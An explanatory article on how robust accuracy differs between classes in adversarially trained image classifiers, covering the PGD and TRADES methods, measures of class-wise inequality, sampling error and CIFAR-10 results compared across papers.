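# Differences in robust accuracy between classes in adversarially trained image classifiers

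## Adversarial training and accuracy by class

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "cat" or "truck". Small changes to the picture, chosen to mislead the classifier, can often make it give a wrong answer, even when a person sees no difference. The most widely used defence is adversarial training, in which the network is trained on pictures changed in this way so that it learns to classify them correctly.

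Researchers usually summarise the result as robust accuracy, the share of all test images that the network still classifies correctly under attack. This share can differ widely between classes. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that still recognised 67% of automobiles under attack but only 17% of cats, although its training set contained equal numbers of each.

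### Adversarial examples and the radius

An adversarial example is an input with a small, worst-case change that makes a model misclassify it. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made the image classifier GoogLeNet misclassify a photograph by shifting its pixel values by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record.

Goodfellow and colleagues explained adversarial examples as the combined effect of many tiny changes. A linear model multiplies each of its *n* input values by a weight and sums the results. If an attacker moves every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by ε*mn*, where *m* is the average size of a weight. The total effect therefore grows with *n*, even though no value moves by more than ε. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, has *n* = 3,072. The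 researchers argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

Two measures of how much an image has changed are common in this literature. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the l-infinity distance between two images as the largest change to any single value, with no limit on how many values change. The l2 distance is the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The radius ε is the largest distance that the attacker may use.

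Most results on CIFAR images (the small photographs described below) use an l-infinity radius of 8/255. An 8-bit file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may change every value by up to 8 steps, about 3% of the range. Some papers write the same radius as 0.031, others as 8. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard, uses l-infinity radii of 8/255 for CIFAR and 4/255 for ImageNet, and an l2 radius of 0.5 for CIFAR-10, with colour values scaled to run from 0 to 1. The two CIFAR radii are not equivalent, since changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives an l2 distance of about 1.74, well over 0.5. An l2 radius of 0.5 allows only about 2.3 steps per value if the change is spread evenly, but the attacker may instead change a few pixels a lot. Both radii are meant to be small enough that no allowed change alters the picture's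 true class.

### How the attacks work

An attack changes an image to increase the loss, L(θ, x, y), which measures how badly a network with parameters θ classifies an image x with true class y. The loss is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the true class. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image, ∇ₓL, gives the direction in which a small change to each colour value increases the loss.

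The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes one full-size step in that direction:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

One step is crude, because the gradient at the original image may be a poor guide to the loss further out. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each:

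$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

Here Π is the projection, which moves the image back to the nearest permitted point whenever a step takes it outside the allowed radius. For an l-infinity radius, this means clipping each pixel value to within ε of its value in the original image. The search usually starts from a random point inside the radius.

Robust accuracy depends considerably on the attack used to measure it. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested a single adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network against each attack at radius 8. It classified 87.3% of unmodified images correctly, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps.

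The results also use the C&W attack, named after Carlini and Wagner, and AutoAttack. The C&W attack replaces cross-entropy with the margin between the network's score for the true class and its highest score for any other class, which directly determines whether the classification is correct. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduces AutoAttack, which combines two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size with two attacks of other kinds. An image passes only if all four attacks fail on it.

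### PGD training and TRADES

Standard training, which uses only unmodified images, gives no protection at these radii. The networks that Xu and colleagues trained this way on CIFAR-10 misclassified every image in every class under a PGD attack of radius 8/255.

PGD training, the method of Mądry and colleagues, builds the attack into the training objective:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

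D is the distribution of images and their true classes, and 𝔼 is the average over it, in practice the average over the training set. δ is the perturbation, and S is the set of permitted perturbations, for instance all those within 8/255. In the inner maximization, an attacker looks for the permitted perturbation that raises the loss on an image most. In the outer minimization, the trainer chooses parameters θ that keep the loss low on the perturbed images. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so training alternates between two approximate steps. PGD perturbs each image in a batch (Mądry and colleagues used 7 steps of size 2/255 on CIFAR-10), and an ordinary training update then adjusts θ to lower the loss on the perturbed images.

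The other standard method is TRADES, from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. It keeps the ordinary loss on the unmodified image and adds a penalty:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\, \ell\big(h_\theta(x_i), y_i\big) + \beta \max_{\|x_i'-x_i\|\le\varepsilon} K\big(h_\theta(x_i), h_\theta(x_i')\big)\Big]$$

In this formula, *n* is the number of training images, h_θ(x) is the list of class probabilities that the network gives for x, and ℓ is cross-entropy. K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two lists of probabilities are the same and grows as they differ more. The penalty depends on how much the prediction can change within the radius, not on the image's true class. If the network gives an image the same wrong answer everywhere within the radius, the penalty is almost zero, and only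 the first term pushes the network to correct the error.

The weight β sets the balance between the two terms. Zhang and colleagues write it as 1/λ and set it to 1 or 6 in their main experiments. For a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10, raising β from 1 to 5 increased accuracy under PGD from 44.7% to 50.6% but reduced accuracy on unmodified images from 87.0% to 81.7%.

Both objectives are averages over images, and neither has a term for classes. A network that does very well on trucks and poorly on cats can therefore reach the same value as one that does moderately well on both.

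### What the accuracy figures mean

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share that it gets right for every perturbation within the stated radius. Class-wise robust accuracy is the same quantity for the test images of one class only. If T_c is the set of test images whose true class is c, and f(x) is the classifier's answer, then

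$$A_{\mathrm{rob}}(c) = \frac{\big|\{x\in T_c : f(x+\delta)=c \text{ for all } \delta\in S\}\big|}{|T_c|}$$

When the classes have equally many test images, the overall robust accuracy is the plain average of these class figures.

Zhang and colleagues split robust error into the images that a classifier gets wrong even without an attack and those it gets right but an attacker can make it misclassify. Xu and colleagues applied this split to each class. Their network classified 65% of unmodified cat images correctly and 17% of attacked ones, so it got 35% wrong without an attack and another 48% wrong only when attacked. For automobiles, clean accuracy was 93% and robust accuracy was 67%, so the corresponding errors were 7% and 26%.

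The definition covers every perturbation within the radius, and no experiment on a large network can check them all. Croce and colleagues note that the exact calculation is intractable in general, and NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Researchers instead run an attack and count the images that the network still classifies correctly. The attack may have missed an adversarial example for some of these images, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value. Methods that prove an image safe give lower bounds, but these are often far below the true value.

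The upper bound can be far above the true robust accuracy. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models. In all but two cases, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. In an extreme case from the RobustBench paper, a defence's robust accuracy fell from a reported 52.4% to 18.5% under AutoAttack, and to 7.4% once Croce and colleagues restarted one of the component attacks 30 times.

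Each class's measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on its true robust accuracy, but the size of the overestimate may differ between classes such as cats and trucks. The measured gap between two classes is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true gap, and a stronger attack may widen or narrow it.

### The datasets

Nearly all the measurements come from three collections of labelled photographs.

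| Dataset | Classes | Training images per class | Test images per class | Weight of one test image in its class's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 0.1 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 500 | 100 | 1 point |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | about 1,281 on average | 50 on average | 2 points |

The CIFAR images measure 32 × 32 pixels. Krizhevsky, who created both CIFAR sets with Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton, states that the per-class counts are exact. The 100 classes of CIFAR-100 fall into 20 superclasses of five classes each, such as "fish" and "trees".

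Papers on CIFAR-10 often give only class numbers. In the official order, these are 0 airplane, 1 automobile, 2 bird, 3 cat, 4 deer, 5 dog, 6 frog, 7 horse, 8 ship and 9 truck. Some papers use "car" for automobile, and at least one counts from 1, which makes cat number 4 and dog number 6. The classes do not overlap, and neither automobile nor truck includes pickup trucks.

ImageNet's test labels are not public, and *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) notes that most publications therefore report accuracy on the 50,000 validation images. The training images come from several search engines, while the validation images come almost entirely from Flickr, so a class may look somewhat different in the two sets. *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) gives the size of the training set as 1,281,167 images. Since that number does not divide evenly among 1,000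 classes, the training classes cannot all be the same size.

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are each balanced, meaning that every class has the same number of training images. Low accuracy on a class therefore cannot be explained by the network having seen too few examples of it, which is a common problem in datasets where some classes are rare.

### How the gap came to notice

The same balance probably helped to hide the problem. Papers reported only the average accuracy. Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021) remark in *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* that few adversarial robustness researchers had looked at individual classes, because the benchmarks all seemed to be balanced.

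In October 2020, Benz, Zhang and colleagues reported in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* that cats were much more vulnerable than other CIFAR-10 classes, and that adversarial training tended to increase differences already present after standard training. Unusually for the field, they wrote the paper for a workshop on pre-registration, so they fixed the protocol before running the experiments, apart from some preliminary results on CIFAR-10. Xu and colleagues called the phenomenon the "robust fairness" problem. "Fairness" here means equal accuracy across classes of images. On these benchmarks it has little to do with the treatment of people, although Xu and colleagues raise face identification as a case where it might. Tian and colleagues then examined six datasets, from handwritten digits to ImageNet, and found differences between classes in all of them. Tian and colleagues described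 the work of Benz and colleagues as parallel and independent.

Both early papers raise concerns about uses in which one class matters more than the rest. Xu and colleagues imagined a traffic-sign recogniser that performs well overall but fails on a few particular signs. Benz and colleagues gave the example of the class "human" in autonomous driving, and added that an attacker can concentrate on the weak class. Average robust accuracy can hide such a class. With ten classes of equal size, a network that withstands attack on 55% of the images in each of nine classes and 5% in the tenth has a robust accuracy of 50%, the same as a network that scores 50% on every class. With ImageNet's thousand classes, a drop from 50% to zero in one class lowers the average by only 0.05 percentage points.

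## How a gap between classes is measured

Attacking a CIFAR-10 network produces ten robust accuracies, one for each class, which most papers condense into one or two numbers. Papers use several different summary numbers, which can rank the same two networks differently.

The worked example here is a network that Tian and colleagues trained with PGD training on CIFAR-10. They attacked it with 20 steps of PGD at a radius of 0.031 and measured these robust accuracies, in percent, listed here from highest to lowest:

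| Automobile | Truck | Airplane | Ship | Horse | Frog | Bird | Dog | Deer | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 71.6 | 66.8 | 63.8 | 63.1 | 59.5 | 57.4 | 39.1 | 38.6 | 36.7 | 25.3 |

The average is 52.2%, but no class is within five points of it. Six classes are above 57% and four are below 40%.

In the formulas below, *C* is the number of classes, *a_c* is the accuracy of class *c* in percent, and *ā* is the average of the class accuracies.

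### Best-to-worst gap and variance

The best-to-worst gap is the simplest measure:

$$\text{gap} = \max_c a_c - \min_c a_c$$

In the example, the gap between the highest and lowest class accuracies is 71.6 − 25.3 = 46.3 points. This measure is easy to understand, but it depends on only two classes. The gap would still be 46.3 points if the other eight classes all had accuracies halfway between the extremes, or if four of them matched automobile and four matched cat.

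Class-wise variance uses every class:

$$V = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}(a_c-\bar a)^2$$

In the example, V is about 224. In the two hypothetical cases with the same gap, it would be 107 and 536. Squaring gives most of the weight to the classes furthest from the average, so cats alone account for 32% of the total, and cats and automobiles together for 49%. Variance is also the same whether a class is unusually good or unusually bad. Nine classes at 50% and one at 90% have the same variance and the same gap as nine at 50% and one at 10%.

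Variance is measured in squared percentage points, which are hard to interpret. Its square root, the standard deviation, is 15.0 points in the example.

Papers also report the variance differently. Ma, Wang and Liu (2022), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Fairness*, express accuracies as fractions, which turns a variance of 224 into 0.0224. Some statisticians divide by *C* − 1 instead of *C*, which gives 249. Tian and colleagues abbreviate class-wise variance to "CV", which in statistics usually means the coefficient of variation, described below.

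### The worst class and the worst 20%

Worst-class accuracy is the minimum of the *a_c*, here 25.3% for cats. It is the most relevant measure when an attacker can choose the class, but it doesn't show how far the other classes are above the minimum, so a network with every class at 25.3% would get the same score.

Pethick, Chrysos and Cevher (2023), in *Revisiting adversarial training for the worst-performing class*, also report the average of the worst 20% of classes. If the accuracies are sorted from lowest to highest as *a*₍₁₎, *a*₍₂₎ and so on, this is

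$$\text{worst 20\%} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} a_{(i)}, \qquad m = 0.2\,C$$

On CIFAR-10, *m* is 2, so the example gives (25.3 + 36.7)/2 = 31.0%. Pethick and colleagues' PGD-trained network had a similar accuracy on its worst class, 23.5%, but averaged only 24.0% over the worst 20% of classes. Its accuracy on the second-worst class must therefore have been 24.5%, compared with 36.7% in the example.

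When there are many classes, the average accuracy over the worst 20% of them is more useful than worst-class accuracy. On CIFAR-100, three of the four training methods that Pethick and colleagues compared left at least one class at 0%, so worst-class accuracy could not distinguish between them. Those three methods averaged between 6.3% and 6.9% on their worst 20% of classes. However, this average can hide a bad class among better ones, and it still leaves out the best 80% of classes.

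### Standard deviation divided by the mean, and the Gini coefficient

The remaining two measures compare the differences between classes with the average accuracy. One is the standard deviation divided by the mean, which statisticians call the coefficient of variation:

$$\frac{\sqrt{V}}{\bar a}$$

This is 15.0/52.2 = 0.29 in the example. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) uses it under the name "normalized standard deviation".

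The other is the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality:

$$G = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{C}\sum_{j=1}^{C}|a_i-a_j|}{2\,C^2\,\bar a}$$

The sum runs over all pairs of classes, including each class paired with itself. In the example, the average difference over these pairs is 16.6 points. Dividing this by 104.4, which is twice the mean, gives a Gini coefficient of about 0.16. The coefficient is 0 when all classes have the same accuracy. With ten classes it cannot exceed 0.9, which it reaches when all the correct classifications are in one class. *GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) applies the coefficient to robustness by class, but uses a score based on the network's confidence instead of accuracy under attack.

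The table compares the example with the invented network from the previous section, which has nine classes at 55% and one at 5%.

| Measure | Network of Tian and colleagues | Nine classes at 55%, one at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 52.2% | 50.0% |
| Best-to-worst gap | 46.3 points | 50.0 points |
| Class-wise variance | 224 | 225 |
| Worst-class accuracy | 25.3% | 5.0% |
| Average of the worst 20% | 31.0% | 30.0% |
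| Standard deviation / mean | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.16 | 0.09 |

Most of these numbers are close for the two networks, although the invented one has a class with almost no protection and the other does not. Only worst-class accuracy clearly shows this difference. The Gini coefficient is much lower for the invented network, indicating more equality, because 36 of its 45 pairs of classes have the same robust accuracy.

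None of these measures shows which class is weakest. Two networks could have identical scores even if one does worst on cats and the other on trucks. With ten classes, the simplest solution is to report all ten accuracies, as Tian and colleagues do.

### Floor and ceiling effects

Accuracy is always between 0% and 100%, so the classes must have similar accuracies when the average is near either limit. With ten classes of equal size, an average of 1% or 99% allows a gap of at most 10 points, which occurs when a single class has all the correct classifications or all the errors.

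A network with no robustness therefore has no gap. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* reports average and worst-class accuracy of 0% under PGD for a ResNet-18 with standard training. The network's best-to-worst gap and variance are both zero, the values for perfect equality. Its standard deviation divided by its mean is 0/0, which the paper prints as a dash. The Gini coefficient is also undefined, because it too divides by the mean.

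The effect also appears when a network's accuracy is just above zero. Ma and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 at a radius of 4/255 and tested it at larger radii. Under FGSM at 16/255, its average accuracy was 29.0% and the variance between classes was 190 squared points. Under PGD at 20/255, the average was 1.1% and the variance was 2. No class was safer under PGD, where the network failed on almost 99% of the images.

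Dividing by the mean does not solve the problem, because small differences become large when the mean is close to zero. For the same two tests, the standard deviation divided by the mean rose from 0.47 to about 1.3.

A measure of improvement can have the same weakness. Zhi, Yu and colleagues, in *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025), propose a "fairness elasticity coefficient" to compare a training method with a baseline:

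$$\text{FEC} = \frac{e^{\Delta A_{\text{worst}}}}{e^{\Delta \bar A}}$$

Here Δ*A*_worst is the change in worst-class accuracy as a fraction of the baseline's worst-class accuracy, and Δ*Ā* is the corresponding change in average accuracy. If the worst class rises from 20% to 25% while the average falls from 50% to 49%, the coefficient is e^(0.25 + 0.02), or about 1.31. If the worst class rises from 1% to 2% and the average stays the same, it is e¹, or about 2.72. On CIFAR-100, the second improvement amounts to one more correctly classified test image. The coefficient is undefined when the baseline's worst-class accuracy is 0%.

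### Absolute and relative measures

The gap and the variance are absolute measures, which do not change if every class gains the same number of points. The Gini coefficient and the standard deviation divided by the mean are relative measures, which do not change if every class's accuracy rises by the same proportion. *When the technical is also normative*, a paper on health inequality, calls these properties translation invariance and scale invariance. No measure of inequality can have both unless all classes are equal, so one kind can rise while the other falls when the average changes.

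Suppose that a new training method raises one class from 20% to 40% and another from 40% to 65%:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracies | 20%, 40% | 40%, 65% |
| Best-to-worst gap | 20 points | 25 points |
| Class-wise variance | 100 | 156 |
| Standard deviation / mean | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Standard deviation / mean, using error rates | 0.14 | 0.26 |

The absolute measures rise because the better class gained more points, while the relative measures of accuracy fall because the weaker class doubled its accuracy. Both results are correct, and *Measuring Coverage in MNCH*, a paper on maternal and child health, describes absolute and relative trends as complementary rather than inconsistent.

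Absolute and relative measures of inequality can disagree for real networks too. In the 2025 distillation paper, a ResNet-18 with standard training had an average accuracy of 18.6% under FGSM, and a PGD-trained ResNet-18 had 56.7%. The paper's figures imply standard deviations across classes of 8.1 and 16.0 points, so the PGD-trained network was about twice as unequal in absolute terms. But it was more equal relative to the mean, with a standard deviation of 0.28 times its average accuracy, against 0.44 for the other network. The measures also disagree for Shah and colleagues' five ImageNet models, where the model with the widest range of class scores had the lowest Gini coefficient.

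Another difficulty, shown in the last row of the table, is that relative measures depend on whether one counts successes or failures. *Using Inequality Measures to Incorporate Environmental Justice into Regulatory Analyses* makes this point about the presence and absence of disease, and it also applies to accuracy and error. In the invented example, relative inequality falls when measured on accuracies but rises when measured on error rates. The gap and the variance are the same whether computed from accuracies or error rates.

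A comparison between standard and adversarial training can reverse depending on whether the standard deviation is divided by the average accuracy or the average error rate. In the distillation paper, dividing by average accuracy gave 0.035 for the standard network on unmodified images and 0.332 for the PGD-trained network under PGD. Dividing by average error rate gives about 0.61 and 0.32. The standard network's ratio is higher here because it made few errors and a large share of them fell in certain classes. A paper that reports only a relative measure should say which rate it used and give the average.

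### Sampling error

Each class accuracy comes from a limited number of test images. Another set of images of the same kind would give a slightly different result, even with the same network and the same attack. If *p* is the true accuracy of a class, written as a fraction, and *n* is the number of test images, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If the test images in a class are independent draws and the true accuracy on that class is 50%, the standard error of the measured accuracy is 1.6 points with 1,000 images and 7.1 points with 50.

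These errors tend to inflate measures of inequality. Even if all classes had the same true robust accuracy, some would score higher than others by chance, and that alone would produce a gap between the highest and lowest scores. In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) studied this problem for differences between groups of people. In their simulations, all the measures they tested, including the gap and the variance, overstated the true differences on average. The overstatement grew when they divided the same number of people into more, smaller groups.

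A normal approximation gives the size of the gap that chance alone would produce. It treats the measured accuracies as *C* independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The expected difference between the highest and lowest draw is then *d*₂σ, where *d*₂ depends only on *C*. SAS's *D2 Function* documentation gives the formula:

$$d_2 = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\Big[1-\big(1-\Phi(x)\big)^C-\Phi(x)^C\Big]dx$$

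Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. The value for ten classes comes from a table in the University of York's *Factors useful in the Construction of Control Charts*, and the other two come from SAS's *The asymptotic expected value of the range for normal data*.

| Dataset | Classes | Test images per class | Assumed true accuracy of every class | σ | *d*₂ | Expected gap from chance |
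|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 1,000 | 50% | 1.58 points | 3.078 | about 5 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 100 | 25% | 4.33 points | 5.015 | about 22 points |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 50 | 25% | 6.12 points | 6.483 | about 40 points |

The assumed accuracies are typical averages for PGD-trained networks on the two CIFAR datasets and for the weaker robust networks on ImageNet. At 50% accuracy, the expected gaps would be about 25 points for CIFAR-100 and 46 for ImageNet. The normal approximation is least certain for ImageNet, where a class's accuracy can vary only in steps of 2 points, but at the assumed accuracy an exact binomial calculation gives almost the same gap, about 39 points.

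The gap in the worked example was 46.3 points, which chance cannot explain. If all ten classes had the same true robust accuracy, the standard deviation of the gap would be about 1.3 points, and even a gap of 9 points would be very unusual. If automobile and cat are treated as chosen in advance, the difference between them has a standard error of about 2 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 42 to 50 points.

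Gaps measured on smaller tests need more caution. Tian and colleagues used only 200 images per class for the C&W attack and for one attack without access to the network's parameters. With so few images, the gap expected from chance at 50% accuracy rises to about 11 points.

The expected gaps in the table should not be subtracted from a measured gap. When the true accuracies differ widely, those differences largely determine which classes come first and last, and chance adds less to the gap. Shah and colleagues derive a limit on the error in the range of their own score without assuming equal classes or a normal distribution. If their argument is applied to accuracies, the measured gap has at least a 95% probability of being within about 11 points of the true gap on CIFAR-10, 41 points on CIFAR-100 and 65 points on ImageNet. These limits are cautious, and the usual error is smaller.

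Worst-class accuracy has a similar bias, because the class with the lowest measured score is likely to have scored below its true accuracy by chance. If all CIFAR-100 classes had a true accuracy of 25%, the lowest score would be about 14% on average. Averaging several of the lowest-scoring classes reduces the bias but does not remove it. The distillation paper uses the worst 10% of classes on CIFAR-100, which is ten classes with 1,000 test images in total. In the example above, their average would still be about 7.5 points below the true accuracy.

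Variance is easier to correct. With division by *C* − 1, Lum and colleagues show that the expected measured variance is the true variance plus the average squared standard error:

$$\mathbb{E}[V_{\text{measured}}] = V_{\text{true}} + \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\sigma_c^2$$

Subtracting an estimate of the last term removes the bias. The correction is about 2 out of 249 squared points in the worked example, and about 16 out of 280 for the PGD-trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 in the distillation paper. Sampling error therefore matters much less for the variance than for the gap, which depends on the extremes.

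Confidence intervals need a further correction. The bootstrap, a common way to compute them, draws new test sets at random from the original one, allowing repeats, and recalculates the measure each time. This resampling adds sampling error to that already in the data. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups of 50 people with equal true accuracy, so the true variance between groups was zero. None of their 1,000 bootstrap intervals contained zero, even after they subtracted the usual correction. When they corrected for both sources of error, which roughly doubles the amount subtracted, 99.7% of the intervals contained zero.

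These calculations leave out the variation between training runs. Pethick and colleagues trained three networks at each of three settings of a method designed to help weak classes. The standard deviation between runs was at most 0.4 points for average robust accuracy, but 1.4 to 5.2 points for worst-class accuracy. The average over the worst 20% of classes was not clearly steadier, at 2.2 to 4.0 points. These figures are rough, with only three runs per setting, but they suggest that a difference of a few points in worst-class accuracy between two networks may come from the training run alone.

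## Gaps on CIFAR-10 under PGD training and TRADES

On CIFAR-10, networks trained with either PGD training or TRADES have roughly 50 percentage points higher robust accuracy on their best class than on their worst. Unless stated otherwise, the figures in this section are robust accuracies under a PGD attack with an l-infinity radius of 8/255.

### One pair of networks, class by class

Tian and colleagues measured accuracy on every class for two networks, the PGD-trained example from the previous section and one trained using TRADES with β = 6. Both are WideResNet-32-10 networks, which have 32 layers, each about ten times as wide as in an ordinary residual network. The attack took 20 steps of size 0.003.

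| | PGD training | TRADES | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automobile | 71.6% | 80.6% | +9.0 |
| Truck | 66.8% | 65.6% | −1.2 |
| Airplane | 63.8% | 67.8% | +4.0 |
| Ship | 63.1% | 71.8% | +8.7 |
| Horse | 59.5% | 66.9% | +7.4 |
| Frog | 57.4% | 59.3% | +1.9 |
| Bird | 39.1% | 37.8% | −1.3 |
| Dog | 38.6% | 43.9% | +5.3 |
| Deer | 36.7% | 40.6% | +3.9 |
| Cat | 25.3% | 29.4% | +4.1 |
| Average | 52.2% | 56.4% | +4.2 |
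| Best-to-worst gap | 46.3 points | 51.2 points | +4.9 |
| Class-wise variance | 224 | 264 | +39 |
| Standard deviation / mean | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |

(The averages here come from the class figures. Tian and colleagues print 52.1% and 56.3%, apparently because they cut off the second decimal instead of rounding.)

TRADES had higher robust accuracy than PGD training on cats, its worst class, but it improved more on automobiles, so its gap is wider. Cats gained about as much as the average class. Most of the widening comes from the most robust classes, with automobiles, ships and horses each gaining between 7 and 9 points. The four hard classes (bird, cat, deer and dog) gained 3 points on average, and the other six gained 5.

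The gap and the variance were both higher under TRADES than under PGD training, but the standard deviation rose in proportion to the average, so relative inequality stayed the same. TRADES removed almost a third of the errors on automobiles but only about a twentieth of those on cats, a much starker difference than in accuracy.

The small losses on birds and trucks could be due to chance, because the standard error of a difference between two networks is about 2 points if their errors are independent.

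Tian and colleagues also tested two variants of adversarial training. MART, which puts more emphasis on training images that the network misclassifies, reached 35.4% on cats with a gap of 42.6 points. HE, which normalises the network's features and weights so that only the angle between them matters, reached 34.5% with a gap of 44.8 points, although a modified attack removed much of its advantage. Both gaps are narrower than under PGD training, but neither variance is lower (235 for MART and 225 for HE, against 224).

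### Results from other papers

Other researchers have usually published only the average and worst-class accuracy. The table adds three sets of results to those of Tian and colleagues and Pethick and colleagues: Xu and colleagues' results, Li and Liu's (2023) from *WAT*, and the baselines from *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness*. Each cell gives the average robust accuracy, then the worst-class accuracy, in percent.

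| Source and year | Network | Attack steps | PGD training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, 2021 | PreAct ResNet-18 | 20 | 43.6 / 17.3 | 50.7 / 22.4 |
| Xu and colleagues, 2021 | WideResNet-28 | 20 | 47.8 / 21.2 | 52.7 / 28.2 |
| Tian and colleagues, 2021 | WideResNet-32-10 | 20 | 52.2 / 25.3 | 56.4 / 29.4 |
| Pethick and colleagues, 2023 | ResNet-18 | 20 | 51.4 / 23.5 | – |
| Pethick and colleagues, 2023 | WideResNet-34-10 | 20 | – | 56.9 / 28.1 |
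| Li and Liu, 2023 | ResNet-18 | 100 | – | 51.7 / 25.2 |
| Li and Liu, 2023 | WideResNet-34-10 | 100 | – | 53.7 / 23.3 |
| *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness*, 2025 | ResNet-18 | 100 | 49.6 / 22.0 | 52.6 / 28.5 |
| *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness*, 2025 | WideResNet-34-10 | 100 | 48.8 / 23.3 | 54.6 / 31.5 |

For the TRADES network in their second row, Pethick and colleagues downloaded the one that Zhang and colleagues had published with the method instead of training their own.

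In every row, the worst class is about half as robust as the average, with ratios from 0.40 to 0.58. The worst class is between 25 and 28 points below the average in all six PGD-trained networks, even though their averages differ by more than 8 points. The gap varies more among the TRADES networks, from 23 to 30 points.

The full gap is similar across papers too, at least for PGD-trained networks of the ResNet-18 type:

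- Xu and colleagues: 48.4 points, between automobile and cat.
- Tian and colleagues, who trained a ResNet-18 as well as their wider network: 52.8 points.
- Pethick and colleagues: about 50 points.
- *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness*: 50.7 points under a 20-step attack, between ships at 71.9% and cats at 21.2%.

The last of these is from 2025, so plain PGD training still produces the gap that researchers measured in 2021. The PGD-trained ResNet-18 in the 2025 distillation paper was about as unequal, with a standard deviation of 0.33 times the average. The average has not changed much either. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) report 51.8% for their PGD-trained baseline in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*.

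This agreement is not surprising, because the training method is the same one that Mądry and colleagues described in 2017, but it makes it unlikely that the gap comes from one group's code. It also means that the figure of "over 30 percentage points", which Shah and colleagues cite from Benz and colleagues, is a cautious description of the gap in these networks.

### Why the figures differ

Worst-class robust accuracy for the three PGD-trained ResNet-18-type networks in the table ranges from 17.3% to 23.5%. Random variation between training runs could explain this whole range. When Pethick and colleagues repeated PGD training three times with different random seeds, worst-class accuracy averaged 20.7% with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. All three figures in the table are within about 1.4 standard deviations of that mean.

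Average robust accuracy in the same three runs was 51.6%, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, so chance does not explain why Xu and colleagues got only 43.6%. The most likely cause is the choice of checkpoint. Robust accuracy on test images often falls late in training, and Pethick and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the best average robust accuracy on images held out from training. Xu and colleagues trained for the same 200 epochs (passes through the training set) but mention no such selection for these baselines.

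The papers also differ in other settings, including the number of steps in the test attack. Pethick and colleagues used 7 attack steps in training. Both *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* and Li and Liu used 10 steps, half as many epochs, and a weaker penalty on large weights. Li and Liu also set aside 300 of the 5,000 training images in each class for validation.

Li and Liu report two different results for a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES. They introduce the problem with an average robust accuracy of 46% and a worst-class accuracy of 23% under 20 steps of PGD, but their main results, shown in the table above, give 51.7% and 25.2% under 100 steps. A longer attack should lower a given network's accuracy, so the two results probably come from different networks or checkpoints. Li and Liu do not explain the difference. In both results, the worst class is about half as robust as the average.

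Comparisons across papers are risky. For a TRADES-trained WideResNet-34-10 attacked with 100 steps of PGD, Li and Liu report a worst-class robust accuracy of 23.3% and *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* reports 31.5%, although their average robust accuracies differ by less than a point. This 8.2-point difference is as large as the advantage of TRADES over PGD training in the 2025 paper.

### Does TRADES help the worst class?

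Comparing the two methods within a paper is safer because the same people trained both networks with similar settings. The table has five such pairs, all with β = 6. In each pair, TRADES had higher average robust accuracy, by 3 to 7 points, and its worst class was more robust by 4 to 8 points. If the method made no difference to the worst class, TRADES would do better on it in all five pairs only about 1 time in 32.

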